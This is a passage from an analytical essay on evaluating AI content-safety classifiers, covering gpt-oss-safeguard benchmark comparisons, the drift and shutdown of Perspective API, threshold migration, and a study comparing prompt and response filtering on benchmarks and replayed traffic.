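| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5 | 80.4 | 76.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1 | 78.7 | 75.9 |

On the internal test, the larger release scores 13.8 points higher than the open model it was built from, which is a good measure of what the extra training achieved. It scores 3.1 points higher than gpt-5-thinking, a general reasoning model, and 5.9 points lower than Safety Reasoner, OpenAI's in-house classifier. Only the last comparison is relevant to whether OpenAI should replace Safety Reasoner with the open model, and on accuracy alone OpenAI should keep Safety Reasoner.

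The smaller release beats gpt-5-thinking by 0.4 points. OpenAI doesn't give the number of test items, but a gap this small could easily be chance even with 10,000 items. The 5.9-point gap would be hard to explain by chance if the test had at least 1,000 items.

The scores are as low as about 50% mostly because the scoring is strict. If every label had the same probability $a$ of being right, independently of the others, the score for $k$ policies would be $a^k$. With five policies, scores of 46.3% and 52.2% would mean that about 86% and 88% of individual labels were right. With ten policies, the figures would be about 93% and 94%. These are only illustrations, because OpenAI does not say how many policies it used and real errors are unlikely to be independent. The measure also combines missed harm and false alarms, so it doesn't show developers how many of each to expect.

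### The ranking on public data

The ranking only partly holds on the public datasets. On the 2022 moderation set, Safety Reasoner and both releases are practically tied, and OpenAI reports that the difference is not statistically significant. On ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts to an open chatbot, Safety Reasoner comes first again, but here gpt-5-thinking beats both releases.

The in-house classifier's 5.9-point lead on the internal test may be more consistent with its leads of two points or less elsewhere than it looks. Under the independence assumption, 5.9 points of multi-policy accuracy is only about two points per label with five policies, and about one with ten.

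OpenAI also chose the policies for these tests, using its internal safety policies (one of them adapted) on the 2022 moderation set and a short hand-written prompt on ToxicChat. In *Exstill* (2026), which tests its developers' own guard models against public ones, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b has an F1 of 78.5% on the moderation set and 74.0% on ToxicChat, which are 4.4 and 5.9 points below OpenAI's figures. Different policy text is a likely reason, though other set-up details can matter too. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) warns that scores from its two testing programs are not interchangeable, even on the same data.

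OpenAI's table omits an important baseline, a dedicated classifier trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled samples. OpenAI acknowledges that such classifiers can still do better than gpt-oss-safeguard and may be worth training for complex risks. A platform with years of moderation decisions may already have one, and the table doesn't show whether gpt-oss-safeguard would be an improvement. OpenAI also warns that gpt-oss-safeguard is too slow and expensive to run easily on all of a platform's content.

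### One model, 25% and 89%

Since the weights are public, outsiders can test gpt-oss-safeguard themselves. Their results differ enormously.

*Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) compared 14 open guards on 79,331 samples and ranked them by recall. A 4-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen Guard came first, with a recall of 84.0%. gpt-oss-safeguard-20b came 13th, with 24.9%.

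Recall alone is a poor basis for choosing a filter, because a program that flags everything has a recall of 100%. That program would rank first in this comparison, and its F1 of about 71% would be higher than that of eight of the 14 guards. Calculated from the published accuracy and recall, the share of safe samples flagged was about 46% for Qwen Guard and 7% for gpt-oss-safeguard. Because these false positive rates are so different, the gap in recall doesn't show which model is the better classifier.

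The winner also depends on how testers count one of Qwen Guard's labels. Qwen Guard can label a text safe, unsafe or "controversial", and Harsh and colleagues counted controversial as unsafe. If they had counted it as safe, Qwen Guard's precision would have risen from 69% to 89%, but its recall would have been 46.8% and it would have come 10th.

The test data are also a problem. Of the 79,331 samples, 67,521, including all the safe ones, are snippets of web text from RealToxicityPrompts. Their labels come from another classifier, Google's Perspective API, with scores above 0.5 counted as unsafe, so most of the test measures agreement with Perspective.

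These labels don't fully explain gpt-oss-safeguard's poor result. On BeaverTails, which has human labels, its recall was also only 36%, compared with 95% for Qwen Guard. But it did better than Qwen Guard on StrongREJECT, a small set of 154 forbidden requests, catching 83% compared with 55%. The testers wrote the policies that gpt-oss-safeguard had to apply, and different wording might have changed its results considerably.

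*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) also tested gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, using 1,100 harmful and 300 harmless prompts and leaving out borderline cases. The model caught 89.0% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. It still ranked only 14th of 24 systems, because this test was easier for nearly all of them. The plain gpt-oss-120b, which scored 11 points below gpt-oss-safeguard-20b on OpenAI's internal test, caught 93.5% of the harmful prompts.

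Qwen came first again, this time with an 8-billion-parameter version and the same strict reading of "controversial". It flagged none of the 300 harmless prompts, whereas the smaller Qwen model had flagged nearly half of the safe web snippets. With the looser reading, its recall would have been 82.3%, placing it 17th.

### Paired tests

Two systems with nearly the same recall can catch quite different prompts. Waibl and colleagues therefore used McNemar's test, which compares two systems' decisions on each prompt and ignores the prompts on which both are right or both are wrong. If system A alone is right on $n_A$ prompts and system B alone on $n_B$, the test statistic is roughly

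$$z = \frac{n_A - n_B}{\sqrt{n_A + n_B}}$$

If the systems are equally good, their disagreements should split about evenly and $z$ should be near zero. Because there were ten such tests, a difference needed a $z$ of about 2.8, rather than the usual 2.0, to count as significant.

The leading Qwen model caught 94.9% of the harmful prompts. IBM's Granite Guardian caught 93.1% and Ministral 3B, a small general model, caught 92.9%. Oddly, Granite Guardian was significantly worse than the leader and Ministral was not, even though Ministral caught fewer prompts. This can happen if Granite Guardian makes nearly the same decisions as the leader and Ministral doesn't. Suppose that Granite Guardian and the leader disagree on 40 prompts, which split 30 to 10. Then $z \approx 3.2$. If Ministral and the leader disagree on 100 prompts, which split 61 to 39, $z = 2.2$. (These splits are invented, but they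 match the differences in recall.)

Paired tests are especially useful for replacing a filter, because the items on which the old and new filters disagree are the ones users would see handled differently after a switch. They also save labeling work. To learn which filter is more accurate on a sample, a company only has to label those items, since the rest affect both scores equally.

### What a ranking tells a company with a filter

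A company that already runs a filter can use public rankings to draw up a shortlist of replacements, but the rankings usually don't include its current filter. If the test data are public, it is worth running the current filter on them, which takes little effort and at least gives results for the old and new systems on the same items.

The company's own traffic and policy are still untested. Even with zero false alarms on 300 harmless prompts, the 95% confidence interval in *BELLS-O* goes up to 1.3%. At that rate, a service with a million messages would have about 13,000 false alarms, compared with about 500 for the incumbent in the earlier example. *BELLS-O* lists the lack of real deployment traffic among its benchmark's limits.

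The categories of harm may not match either. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) criticises existing benchmarks for using improvised lists of risks that have little to do with the safety policies organisations follow. A later version, *PolyGuard*, draws on guidelines from eight fields, including finance and law, and finds that many guards' scores vary widely between kinds of risk. A bank that picks the guard with the best average score could easily get one that performs badly on financial advice.

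Who runs the comparison also matters. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, partnered with the chipmaker NVIDIA on *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, which tests NVIDIA's guards among others. Artificial Analysis says it did the analysis independently and publishes all its prompts, which makes the test much easier to check. But NVIDIA's guards ran with the templates NVIDIA designed for them, while gpt-oss-safeguard had to apply one broad policy that Artificial Analysis wrote for all three datasets. This is hard to avoid with a model that needs a policy, and the policy followed OpenAI's guide, but a low score could still reflect the policy rather than the model.

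The benchmark's headline score is the average F1 over the three datasets, so XSTest, with 450 prompts, counts as much as ToxicChat, with 5,083. Many of the XSTest prompts are harmless questions that sound dangerous. For a platform whose traffic looks like ToxicChat, the ToxicChat result is a better guide than the average. Artificial Analysis concludes that no single guardrail is best and that the choice depends on how much misses and false alarms harm the product.

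### Should closed systems be baselines?

None of these rankings includes Safety Reasoner or Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. Researchers disagree about how much this matters, and the debate predates gpt-oss-safeguard.

When GPT-4 was new, researchers in language processing were unsure whether they had to compare their work with it. Rogers (2023), in *Closed AI Models Make Bad Baselines*, argued that they did not: "That which is not open and reasonably reproducible cannot be considered a requisite baseline" (quoted by Willison (2023), in *3rd April 2023*). Under this rule, researchers may still report a comparison with a closed model, but reviewers should not demand one.

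This rule makes sense because outsiders can't check whether a closed model trained on the test questions, and its owner may change it before anyone repeats the experiment. OpenAI also has not published Safety Reasoner's size or training data, so outsiders can't tell whether its 5.9-point lead comes from a better method or just a bigger model.

The argument for including closed systems is that users actually encounter them. People who use ChatGPT rely on OpenAI's in-house safeguards, and a ranking of open guards can't show how good those are. The French research centre CeSIA faced this problem with BELLS, the predecessor of *BELLS-O*. In early 2025, its researchers found that general models, when simply asked whether a prompt was harmful, did better than the specialised products they tested. But as they explain in *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, they had no access to frontier companies'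 monitoring systems, and they called for third parties to get it. Their finding therefore applied only to products on the market. *BELLS-O* has since found that specialised guards match the best general models at content moderation.

Open models are imperfect substitutes for closed ones. *CorrectGuard* (2026), which tries to predict when a closed guard's verdict is wrong, uses gpt-oss-safeguard-20b and two other open guards as substitutes. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) uses the 120b version as a baseline for its own classifiers. Both choices satisfy Rogers's rule, but a classifier that narrowly beats gpt-oss-safeguard-120b may still be worse than the system OpenAI was already using in 2025.

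Rogers is right about papers that propose a new method, since a comparison that nobody can repeat is weak evidence that the method works. But her rule is a bad guide to whether a company should replace its filter or whether its users are well protected. Those questions require a comparison with the closed classifier already in use, which at present only its owner can run. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing a result in which its open-weight release does worse than its in-house classifier, but readers cannot check the 52.2% figure.

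Outside researchers could test a company's safety classifier by giving the company a secret test set and publishing only the overall error rates. Attackers would learn little from those rates, and the public would no longer depend on the company's choice of test. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, examine what access outside researchers need to study models that developers don't release.

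## Perspective API: a deployed service used as the research standard

Perspective API scores how toxic a piece of text is. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, launched it in 2017. Like OpenAI's Safety Reasoner, it is a closed system, but outsiders can use it for free. News sites used it to moderate comments and researchers used it to measure toxicity, so it became both an incumbent and a research baseline. But Jigsaw kept retraining it, often without telling anyone, and gave users no way to call an earlier version. Scores from 2020 and 2023 therefore came from different classifiers, but researchers often compared them.

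### From comment sections to benchmarks

Nieman Lab (2017) reported that Jigsaw was testing the service at launch with the New York Times, the Guardian, the Economist and Wikipedia. Jigsaw counted a comment as toxic if it was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. The toxicity score runs from 0 to 1.

The New York Times had comments open on about 10% of its articles in 2016. Perspective let the newspaper open comments on three times as many, according to Adams (2018), a product manager at Jigsaw. Its moderators used the scores to decide which comments to review first. Coral, comment software for news sites, came with a default toxicity threshold of 0.8. FACEIT, a gaming platform, used the score to warn or ban players. By February 2021, the service was handling 500 million requests a day, according to Jigsaw (2021). Jigsaw also credited it with a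 20% fall in toxic messages on FACEIT, compared with the platform without Perspective rather than with another classifier.

*Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) found 241 papers that used or studied the service. Of these, 83 tested Perspective itself, 140 used it as a measuring tool, and 18 were critiques. The 140 used it to grade language models (61 papers), study online debate (50) or remove toxic text from training data (29). Perspective was free and fast, covered 18 languages, and had better documentation than most commercial services. Two influential benchmarks also built it in. RealToxicityPrompts tests how toxically a language model continues 100,000 snippets of web text, and Stanford's HELM compares language models on dozens of tasks, including that one. After that, comparing a new model with published results required Perspective scores too.

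Its popularity is weak evidence of its accuracy. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study of tweets by members of the US Congress in which Perspective's F1 score against human judgements of incivility was at most 0.33 at any threshold. In another study they cite, Perspective did very poorly at finding hate speech under realistic conditions but still beat the academic models.

### How retraining breaks a comparison

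Jigsaw had good reasons to retrain Perspective. Slang and slurs change, and early versions made embarrassing mistakes. The 2020 version gave "Arthropods are invertebrate animals that" a toxicity score of 0.84, and the 2023 version gave it 0.11. The score for a sentence about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, fell from 0.87 to 0.01. People who use Perspective to moderate comments want these corrections as soon as possible.

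A researcher needs the opposite, an instrument that stays the same. Suppose that a paper compares a new system $A$ with an older system $B$, and takes $B$'s toxicity from an earlier paper. If $m_{\text{old}}$ and $m_{\text{new}}$ are the toxicity levels that the two versions of Perspective measure, the apparent improvement is

$$m_{\text{old}}(B) - m_{\text{new}}(A) = \underbrace{\big[m_{\text{new}}(B) - m_{\text{new}}(A)\big]}_{\text{difference between the systems}} + \underbrace{\big[m_{\text{old}}(B) - m_{\text{new}}(B)\big]}_{\text{change in Perspective}}$$

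The paper reports the sum as if it were the first term. If the newer version generally gives lower scores, the second term is positive and every new system looks better than it is.

### What happened when researchers rescored old texts

In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) measured how Perspective's scores had changed by rescoring old texts. They started with the prompts of RealToxicityPrompts, whose published scores date from before September 2020. In February 2023, 11,676 prompts scored above 0.5, down from 21,744, a drop of 46% (the paper's text gives 49%). About 10,000 prompts had changed from toxic to non-toxic, and only 232 had changed the other way.

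This also affects the ranking of open guard models by Harsh and colleagues, who took most of their test data from RealToxicityPrompts. If they used the published labels, nearly half of the snippets they counted as unsafe may be ones that Perspective no longer rates as toxic. A guard that correctly did not flag those snippets would have received a lower recall score.

Language models' results also changed. The usual test has a model continue each prompt 25 times, takes the highest toxicity score of the 25, and averages these maxima over all prompts. According to a summary by Pozzobon (2023), GPT-3's result on toxic prompts fell from 0.75 to 0.62, even though the continuations were identical.

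The change was also fast enough to affect new work. UDDIA, a method for making language models less toxic, was published in late 2022 with a score of 33.2% on this measure, alongside baseline figures taken from a 2021 paper. A few months later, the same UDDIA outputs scored 23.6%, and Pozzobon and colleagues found no announcement from Jigsaw that would explain the drop. After they rescored all the methods, UDDIA looked more toxic relative to the others than it had in its own paper, while another method, DAPT, looked less toxic.

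HELM added models over time and kept each model's original scores. In April 2023, when the benchmark was less than six months old, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the stored outputs of all 37 models. HELM's main toxicity measure is the share of continuations that Perspective counts as toxic. Rescoring changed this value for 13 models and changed the ranks of 24. OpenAI's text-curie-001 went from 0.107 to 0.090 and rose from 35th place to 23rd. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell three places, although its value stayed at 0.101.

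These jumps in rank exaggerate the changes because the models' results were close together. After rescoring, only 0.018 separated 17th place from 34th. Each model had produced about 5,000 continuations, so chance alone would typically move a value near 0.09 by about 0.004, and many of the ranks meant little even before rescoring. The least toxic models hardly moved. Several came from Cohere, where Pozzobon and colleagues worked, but Cohere's models were at the top both before and after, so the rescoring didn't particularly favour them.

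### A gain that disappears

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a company wants to know whether a new filter for its chatbot's replies is better than the old one. For each filter, it takes 10,000 replies that passed and counts how many get a Perspective score above 0.5.

| | Scored in 2021 | Scored in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Replies that passed the old filter | 800 | 510 |
| Replies that passed the new filter | – | 500 |

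The company has the old filter's count of 800 on file from 2021. It measures the new filter in 2023, gets 500, and concludes that the new filter lets through 37.5% fewer toxic replies. Then someone finds the old replies and rescores them on the same day as the new ones, and the old filter's count drops to 510. The change in Perspective accounts for 290 of the apparent gain of 300, and the filter for only 10. A difference of 10 is well within chance variation, which is typically about 30.

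The same mistake can make a worse filter look better. If the old replies had scored 450 in 2023, the new filter would have been worse than the one it was about to replace, but comparing it with the stored figure would still have shown a large improvement.

### Rescore, freeze and record

The most useful rule is to score the candidate's and the baseline's texts together, which is possible only if someone kept the baseline's texts. Pozzobon and colleagues advise researchers to publish their models' outputs, and to treat old scores as outdated if the outputs are not available.

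Researchers also have to rescore the prompts, because papers usually report results separately for toxic and non-toxic prompts and use the old scores to sort them. Models looked less toxic when Pozzobon and colleagues rescored only the continuations than when they rescored the prompts as well. With the old labels, the "toxic" group still contained thousands of sentences like the one about arthropods, which are unlikely to lead a model to write anything offensive.

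Rescoring every model each time a new one joins a leaderboard is a lot of work. Pozzobon and colleagues suggest scoring a fixed control set of texts each time instead, and rescoring all the models only if the control scores change. The check takes little work and would have caught a shift as large as the one in RealToxicityPrompts, but a small control set could easily miss an update that affects only one language or a few slurs.

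A frozen copy of the classifier is better still, because anyone can then repeat the measurement. This requires an open-weight classifier, since users of a hosted service can't copy the model. But a frozen classifier slowly goes out of date, and if it doesn't recognise this year's slurs, its scores won't reflect a filter's success in catching them. It seems best to keep the frozen copy for comparisons over time, use a current classifier as well, and run both on the same texts at every update to measure how much the scores change.

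Recording the version takes almost no effort. ORES, a Wikimedia service that estimates whether a Wikipedia edit is damaging, returned a version number with every score. Before one update, Wikimedia (2016) showed users that the same edit's probability would fall from 0.286 under version 0.1.1 to 0.180 under version 0.1.2. Perspective provides no version number, so researchers can only record the date. Later readers can tell from the date that two scores may not be comparable, but they can't use it to recover the older classifier.

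Perspective flags African-American English and LGBTQIA+ content too often. Hartmann and colleagues describe a loop in which developers used Perspective to remove toxic text from training data and then used it again to grade the resulting models. A model trained without the text Perspective wrongly flags can get an excellent toxicity score because it has inherited the same mistake. Scoring the model and its baseline on the same day would not reveal this.

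### After the shutdown

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of service. Jigsaw stopped accepting access requests in February 2026 and offers no direct migration support. It says it is closing the service because AI has advanced and there is less demand for a standalone tool of this kind.

Nobody will be able to score texts with Perspective from January 2027, so Hartmann and colleagues have published its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Developers of a new classifier can run it on the same texts and see where its scores differ from Perspective's. But the archive won't include texts written by a language model released in 2027. To compare that model with an older one, researchers will need the older model's outputs and a different classifier to score both.

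The archive's scores may come from more than one version of Perspective, because scoring ran from 22 May to 28 August 2026 and Jigsaw could have updated the service during that time. Perspective doesn't report its version, so the best an outsider can do is record the time of every request, as Hartmann and colleagues did. They also published record identifiers instead of the texts, for privacy and licensing reasons, so some texts may become impossible to find.

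They propose ten requirements for a successor but do not offer a working system. The technical requirements include citable versions, a clear statement of what the tool measures, separate validation for each language, scores that reflect how far people agree, and attention to who is speaking and to whom. On governance, they want open weights and training data, independence from any one company and from the models under evaluation, a say for affected communities, outside audits, and funding from several institutions. Meta set a precedent for moving such a project out of a company when it handed Dynabench, a benchmarking platform, to the non-profit MLCommons in 2022. But they have not estimated the cost of a successor, and they acknowledge that no durable funding model exists.

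They find that no available classifier has both proper versioning and a clear definition of what it measures. Detoxify, the most used open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's datasets. OpenAI's free moderation service offers an alias whose underlying model may change, which would repeat the problem with Perspective. They object to open guard models such as Llama Guard because users write the policy prompt and seldom track its versions. This is a fair complaint about the field, but a single team can avoid the problem by saving its prompt along with the weights.

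### Why a threshold of 0.8 does not carry over

More immediately, a site that uses Perspective today has a threshold chosen for Perspective's scores, and another classifier's scores may mean something quite different. On GitHub, a user of Detoxify asked whether to adopt the 0.7 threshold that social scientists use with Perspective. The reply was that 0.7 sounded like a good starting point, but the choice would depend on the use and on the tolerance for each kind of error.

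It can be a bad starting point even if the new classifier is just as good. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw normalised Perspective's scores on a dataset that was half toxic. Suppose that a score $s$ is the true probability of toxicity on such a dataset. On a site where a share $b$ of comments is toxic, and toxic and harmless comments otherwise resemble those in the dataset, the probability is

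$$p = \frac{bs}{bs + (1-b)(1-s)}$$

If 5% of a site's comments are toxic, a Perspective score of 0.8 corresponds to only a 17% probability that a comment is toxic. If the site switched to a classifier that ranked comments in the same order but reported the true probability for that site, it would have to set the threshold at 0.17 to flag the same comments. Keeping the threshold at 0.8 would be equivalent to raising the old one to about 0.99, and the site would stop flagging most comments that Perspective scored between 0.8 and 0.99. Real classifiers also rank comments differently, so no formula can convert the threshold exactly.

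To choose the new threshold, the site can run both classifiers on a sample of its own recent comments. If Perspective flags 3% of them at 0.8, the site can start with the threshold at which the new classifier also flags 3%. This keeps the moderators' workload about the same, but people still need to label a sample of the comments on which the two classifiers disagree. The site should check each language separately, because Perspective scores German text higher than comparable text in other languages. A single new threshold could therefore change how strictly the site treats its German users. The site has to collect the Perspective scores before the end of December.

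The switch is easier for a site that uses the scores only to sort a queue for moderators, because only the order matters. For other uses, ORES offered a way round the problem. *More/better model information and "threshold optimizations"*, a Wikimedia post, explains that a tool could ask for the threshold that gives 90% recall instead of using a fixed number. A tool that asks again after each update gets a threshold suited to the new model, though the 90% figure is only as reliable as the labelled edits used to estimate it.

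Some sites will replace the Perspective score with a language model's classification. Discourse, which makes forum software, recommends that users of its Perspective plugin move to its AI plugin, where a general language model sorts posts according to instructions. If the model answers only yes or no, a site has no score to which it can apply its old threshold. The operating point then depends on the model and the wording of the instructions, so changing either can shift it.

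## Where to place a filter: benchmark results against a replay of live traffic

A company that has picked a classifier and a threshold still has to decide whether to check the user's prompt, the model's response, or both. *Choosing Where and How to Moderate* (Hu, Park and colleagues, 2026) compares these placements on benchmarks and on two days of real traffic. When the prompt check was dropped and the response check kept, the number of harmful responses that got through rose 2.5-fold on the main benchmark and by 1.7% in the real traffic. Both tests used the same comparator and candidate and differed only in their data.

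### Filtering both sides or only the response

Hu and colleagues, who work at Microsoft and at Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, use Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety as their filter. It rates text as Safe, Low, Medium or High for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and they block anything rated Medium or above. Microsoft's *default safety policies* apply the same threshold to both prompts and responses, so filtering both is the likely incumbent for an Azure cloud customer, and response-only filtering is the candidate.

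A prompt check stops a harmful request before the model writes anything, but it also stops requests that the model would have handled safely. A response check judges the text the user would see, but the service has to hold that text back until the check is done, or retract it after the user has started reading. The check may also come too late for an AI agent, which could already have sent an email or deleted a file.

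### The benchmark results

For the main benchmark, trained annotators wrote 1,250 prompts, and GPT-4 or GPT-5.1 answered them. People then labelled every prompt and response. A response counts as useful if it is harmless and relevant, and a refusal is relevant if it refers to what the user asked. The counts below are calculated from the published rates.

| Placement | Useful responses | Harmful responses shown | Blocked turns | Blocked turns with a harmless prompt |
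|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 1,175 | 46 | 0 | 0 |
| Prompt only | 598 | 16 | 622 | 41 |
| Response only | 1,071 | 30 | 120 | 26 |
| Both | 573 | 12 | 651 | 65 |

Response-only filtering gives 498 more useful responses than filtering both prompts and responses, but at least 459 of these are harmless replies to harmful prompts, since it unblocks only 39 harmless prompts. Many of the 459 would be refusals. The measure counts a refusal tailored to the request as useful and the filter's stock message as useless. A tailored refusal is probably a bit better for the user, but few companies would accept more harmful responses to get it.

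The model's own safety training explains most of the pattern. The model responded harmfully to only 37 of the 618 harmful prompts, so the prompt filter was mostly blocking requests that the model could handle safely by itself.

Hu and colleagues suggest that a company first set a ceiling on the share of turns that end in a harmful response, and then choose the most useful placement that meets it. On this benchmark, that is response-only filtering if the ceiling is 2.40% or higher, and prompt-only filtering if it is at least 1.28% but below 2.40%. Filtering both prompts and responses is the only option for a ceiling from 0.96% up to 1.28%, and no placement meets a lower one.

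They repeated the comparison on 5,654 prompts from ToxicChat, using a different filter, GPT-5 responses, and language models as graders. Response-only filtering was again more useful than filtering both prompts and responses (92.6% of turns versus 83.2%), but it again let through more harmful responses (35 versus 11).

### Two days of production traffic

Hu and colleagues then replayed 150,454 production inputs from two days under both placements. The counts in this table follow from the rates they published.

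| | Both | Response only | Change in count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked turns | 224 (0.1489%) | 172 (0.1143%) | −52 |
| Blocked turns with a harmless prompt | 178 (0.1183%) | 140 (0.0931%) | −38 |
| Harmful responses shown | 118 (0.0785%) | 120 (0.0798%) | +2 |

The first two rates are shares of all turns, while the third is a share of the responses shown (150,230 with both filters and 150,282 with one). This difference in denominators hardly matters in the replay because the filters block so little.

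The choice between reporting the rate and the number of harmful responses matters a lot on the benchmark, where using both filters blocks more than half of all turns. Removing one filter raises the number from 12 to 30, but raises the rate by only a third, from 2.00% to 2.65% of responses shown. When Hu and colleagues lowered the threshold to Low, removing the filter reduced the rate from 7.20% to 6.23%, although the number rose from about 27 to 46. Anyone who read only that rate would conclude that removing a filter had made the service safer.

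Hu and colleagues use "false positive" in a slightly unusual way. They count any blocked turn with a harmless prompt as a false positive and a failure for the customer, even if the response was harmful. In one of their examples, a harmless sentence about the thumbscrew led GPT-4 to describe how the device crushed fingers, and annotators rated the response as Medium violence. Blocking that response would count as a false positive, so some of the 140 blocks may have been correct.

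### Why the benchmark rates don't carry over

In the benchmark, dropping the prompt check produced 18 more harmful responses per 1,250 turns. If Microsoft had projected the benchmark results onto the 150,454 turns in these two days of traffic, it would have predicted about 2,170 more harmful responses and about 4,690 fewer false positives. In the replay there were two more harmful responses and 38 fewer false positives.

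Hu and colleagues warn against this projection because their benchmarks contain a lot of harmful material (about half of the prompts on the main one), while most production traffic is harmless.

Correcting the projection for the share of harmful prompts would make it less accurate. Filtering both prompts and responses blocks 10.3% of the benchmark's harmless prompts, and response-only filtering blocks 4.1%. In traffic where nearly every prompt is harmless, that difference would mean about 9,300 fewer false positives, which is even further from 38. The benchmark's harmless prompts are much harder to classify than ordinary ones, such as a request to fix a spreadsheet. Annotators wrote them for a test about hate, sex, violence and self-harm, and rated 236 of the 632 as Low rather than Safe.

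The benchmark also understates how many false positives are avoided for each additional harmful response, showing about two where the replay shows 19. A company could reasonably reject the tradeoff at two but accept it at 19.

Hu and colleagues say that the replay supports the direction of their benchmark results, but it could not have shown the opposite direction if both placements judge the same response. In that case, removing the prompt check can only unblock turns, so blocks can't rise and the number of harmful responses can't fall. The replay does add information about the size of the changes.

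### Labels from an automatic grader

An automatic grader assigned the harm labels in the replay, because Microsoft's privacy and legal rules did not let anyone read the production content. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody validated these labels. The reduction of 52 blocks is reliable because it counts the filter's own decisions, but the other two rows of the table depend on the grader.

Much of the harm that even a very good grader reports could be false positives. If the grader wrongly labelled 0.05% of harmless responses as harmful, it would add about 75 false cases, more than half of the 118. The graders that Hu and colleagues used on ToxicChat wrongly labelled about 2.6% of harmless prompts, judging by their published precision and recall.

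The difference between the two placements may be more reliable than either total. If each prompt had a single response, the counts can differ only on the 52 newly unblocked responses, which a person could read in an afternoon. Without that check, a grader that misses half of all harmful responses would count four extra cases as two.

### McNemar's test when the overlap is unknown

McNemar's test, which Waibl and colleagues used to compare guard models, needs only the turns on which two systems disagree. Let $b$ be the number of harmless prompts that only the incumbent blocks, and $c$ the number that only the candidate blocks. Hu and colleagues give these disagreements for their benchmarks but not for the replay. The totals are enough to put limits on the result, though. If both placements block the same $k$ harmless prompts, then $b = 178 - k$ and $c = 140 - k$, so

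$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}} = \frac{38}{\sqrt{318-2k}}$$

$z$ ranges from 2.1 with no overlap to 6.2 with the greatest possible overlap, $k = 140$. The whole range is above the usual cut-off of 1.96, so the fall in false positives is significant whatever the overlap.

For harmful responses, the totals are 118 and 120, and the same calculation gives

$$z = \frac{2}{\sqrt{238-2k}}$$

where $k$ is now the number of harmful responses that both placements show. This is 0.13 with no overlap and 1.4 with complete overlap, so the rise is not significant in either case.

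The formula is an approximation that works best when there are many disagreements. When there are few, the usual advice is to use an exact test, which treats each disagreement as a coin toss. But the exact test did badly in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013), which compared versions of the test in 9,595 scenarios with no real difference. A test at the 5% level should give a false alarm in at most 5% of such cases, and ideally close to 5%. The exact test's false alarm rate never reached 4%, so it misses real differences unnecessarily often. The approximate test's rate exceeded 5% in 29% of the scenarios, but was never above 5.4%.

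Fagerland and colleagues favour the "mid-p" version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact two-sided p-value. In their comparison, its false-positive rate never exceeded 5%, and it detected real differences almost as often as the approximate test. When there are only two disagreements and both go the same way, the exact p-value is 0.5 and the mid-p value is 0.25.

No version of the test could have given a significant result with only two disagreements. Even if every disagreement goes the same way, the exact test requires at least six for significance, and the mid-p version at least five. With five extra harmful responses in the replay instead of two, the exact test would still have shown no significant difference.

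### How much extra harm the replay allows

A company that wants to drop the prompt check needs to know how large the rise in harm could be, which the p-value doesn't tell it. The difference $b - c$ has a standard error of about $\sqrt{b+c}$, so the 95% interval is roughly

$$(b-c) \pm 1.96\sqrt{b+c}$$

With no overlap, the change in the number of harmful responses is $2 \pm 30$, so the data would be compatible with anything from 28 fewer to 32 more, a rise of 27%. With complete overlap, there are only two disagreements, which is too few for the approximation. An exact interval for a count of two runs from 0.2 to 7.2, so the rise could be at most about 6%.

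| Overlap | $z$ for false positives | $z$ for harmful responses | Largest rise in harm within the 95% interval | Per million turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1 | 0.13 | 32 (27%) | 214 |
| Complete | 6.2 | 1.4 | 7 (6%) | 48 |

Complete overlap is likely if Hu and colleagues generated one response to each prompt and applied both placements to it, as they did in their benchmark comparisons. There were 498 turns that were useful with the response filter alone but not with both filters, and none where the reverse was true.

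If they generated a new response for each placement, the overlap could be much smaller. Language models can give different answers to the same prompt, and *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) finds that many more prompts produce at least one harmful response when researchers sample repeatedly. Publishing $b$ and $c$ for the replay would resolve this question without revealing any user's messages.

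The intervals understate the real uncertainty because turns from the same person are not independent, as with Anthropic's red-teaming counts. They also don't account for grader errors. Two days of traffic may miss questions people ask during an election or a war.

None of this shows that filtering only responses is as safe as filtering both prompts and responses. Hu and colleagues say the same of their own tests and add that a claim of equivalence needs a margin fixed in advance. Medical regulators use such margins in non-inferiority tests. On the evidence available, the switch looks good for an ordinary chat service if the grader didn't miss much. It would be harder to justify for a service where a single harmful response could be disastrous.

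### Failures that never appeared

Some failures are so rare that a test finds none at all. If a failure has probability $p$ on each turn, the chance of seeing none in $n$ turns is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that still gives at least a 5% chance of seeing none satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the rule of three. Drug-safety specialists use it for side effects that no one in a trial experienced, and regulators require it, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

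Hu and colleagues' study has a good example. They also tried having a language model rewrite flagged responses, with the filter checking each rewrite before the user sees it. This raised usefulness on the main benchmark from 85.7% to 95.0%, and the same 30 harmful responses got through as with blocking. People read all 117 rewrites that passed the filter and found none harmful. By the rule of three, up to 2.6% of such rewrites could still be harmful. (The rewrites had a different problem. Some that dealt with subjects close to self-harm left out crisis hotlines that the original response had included.)

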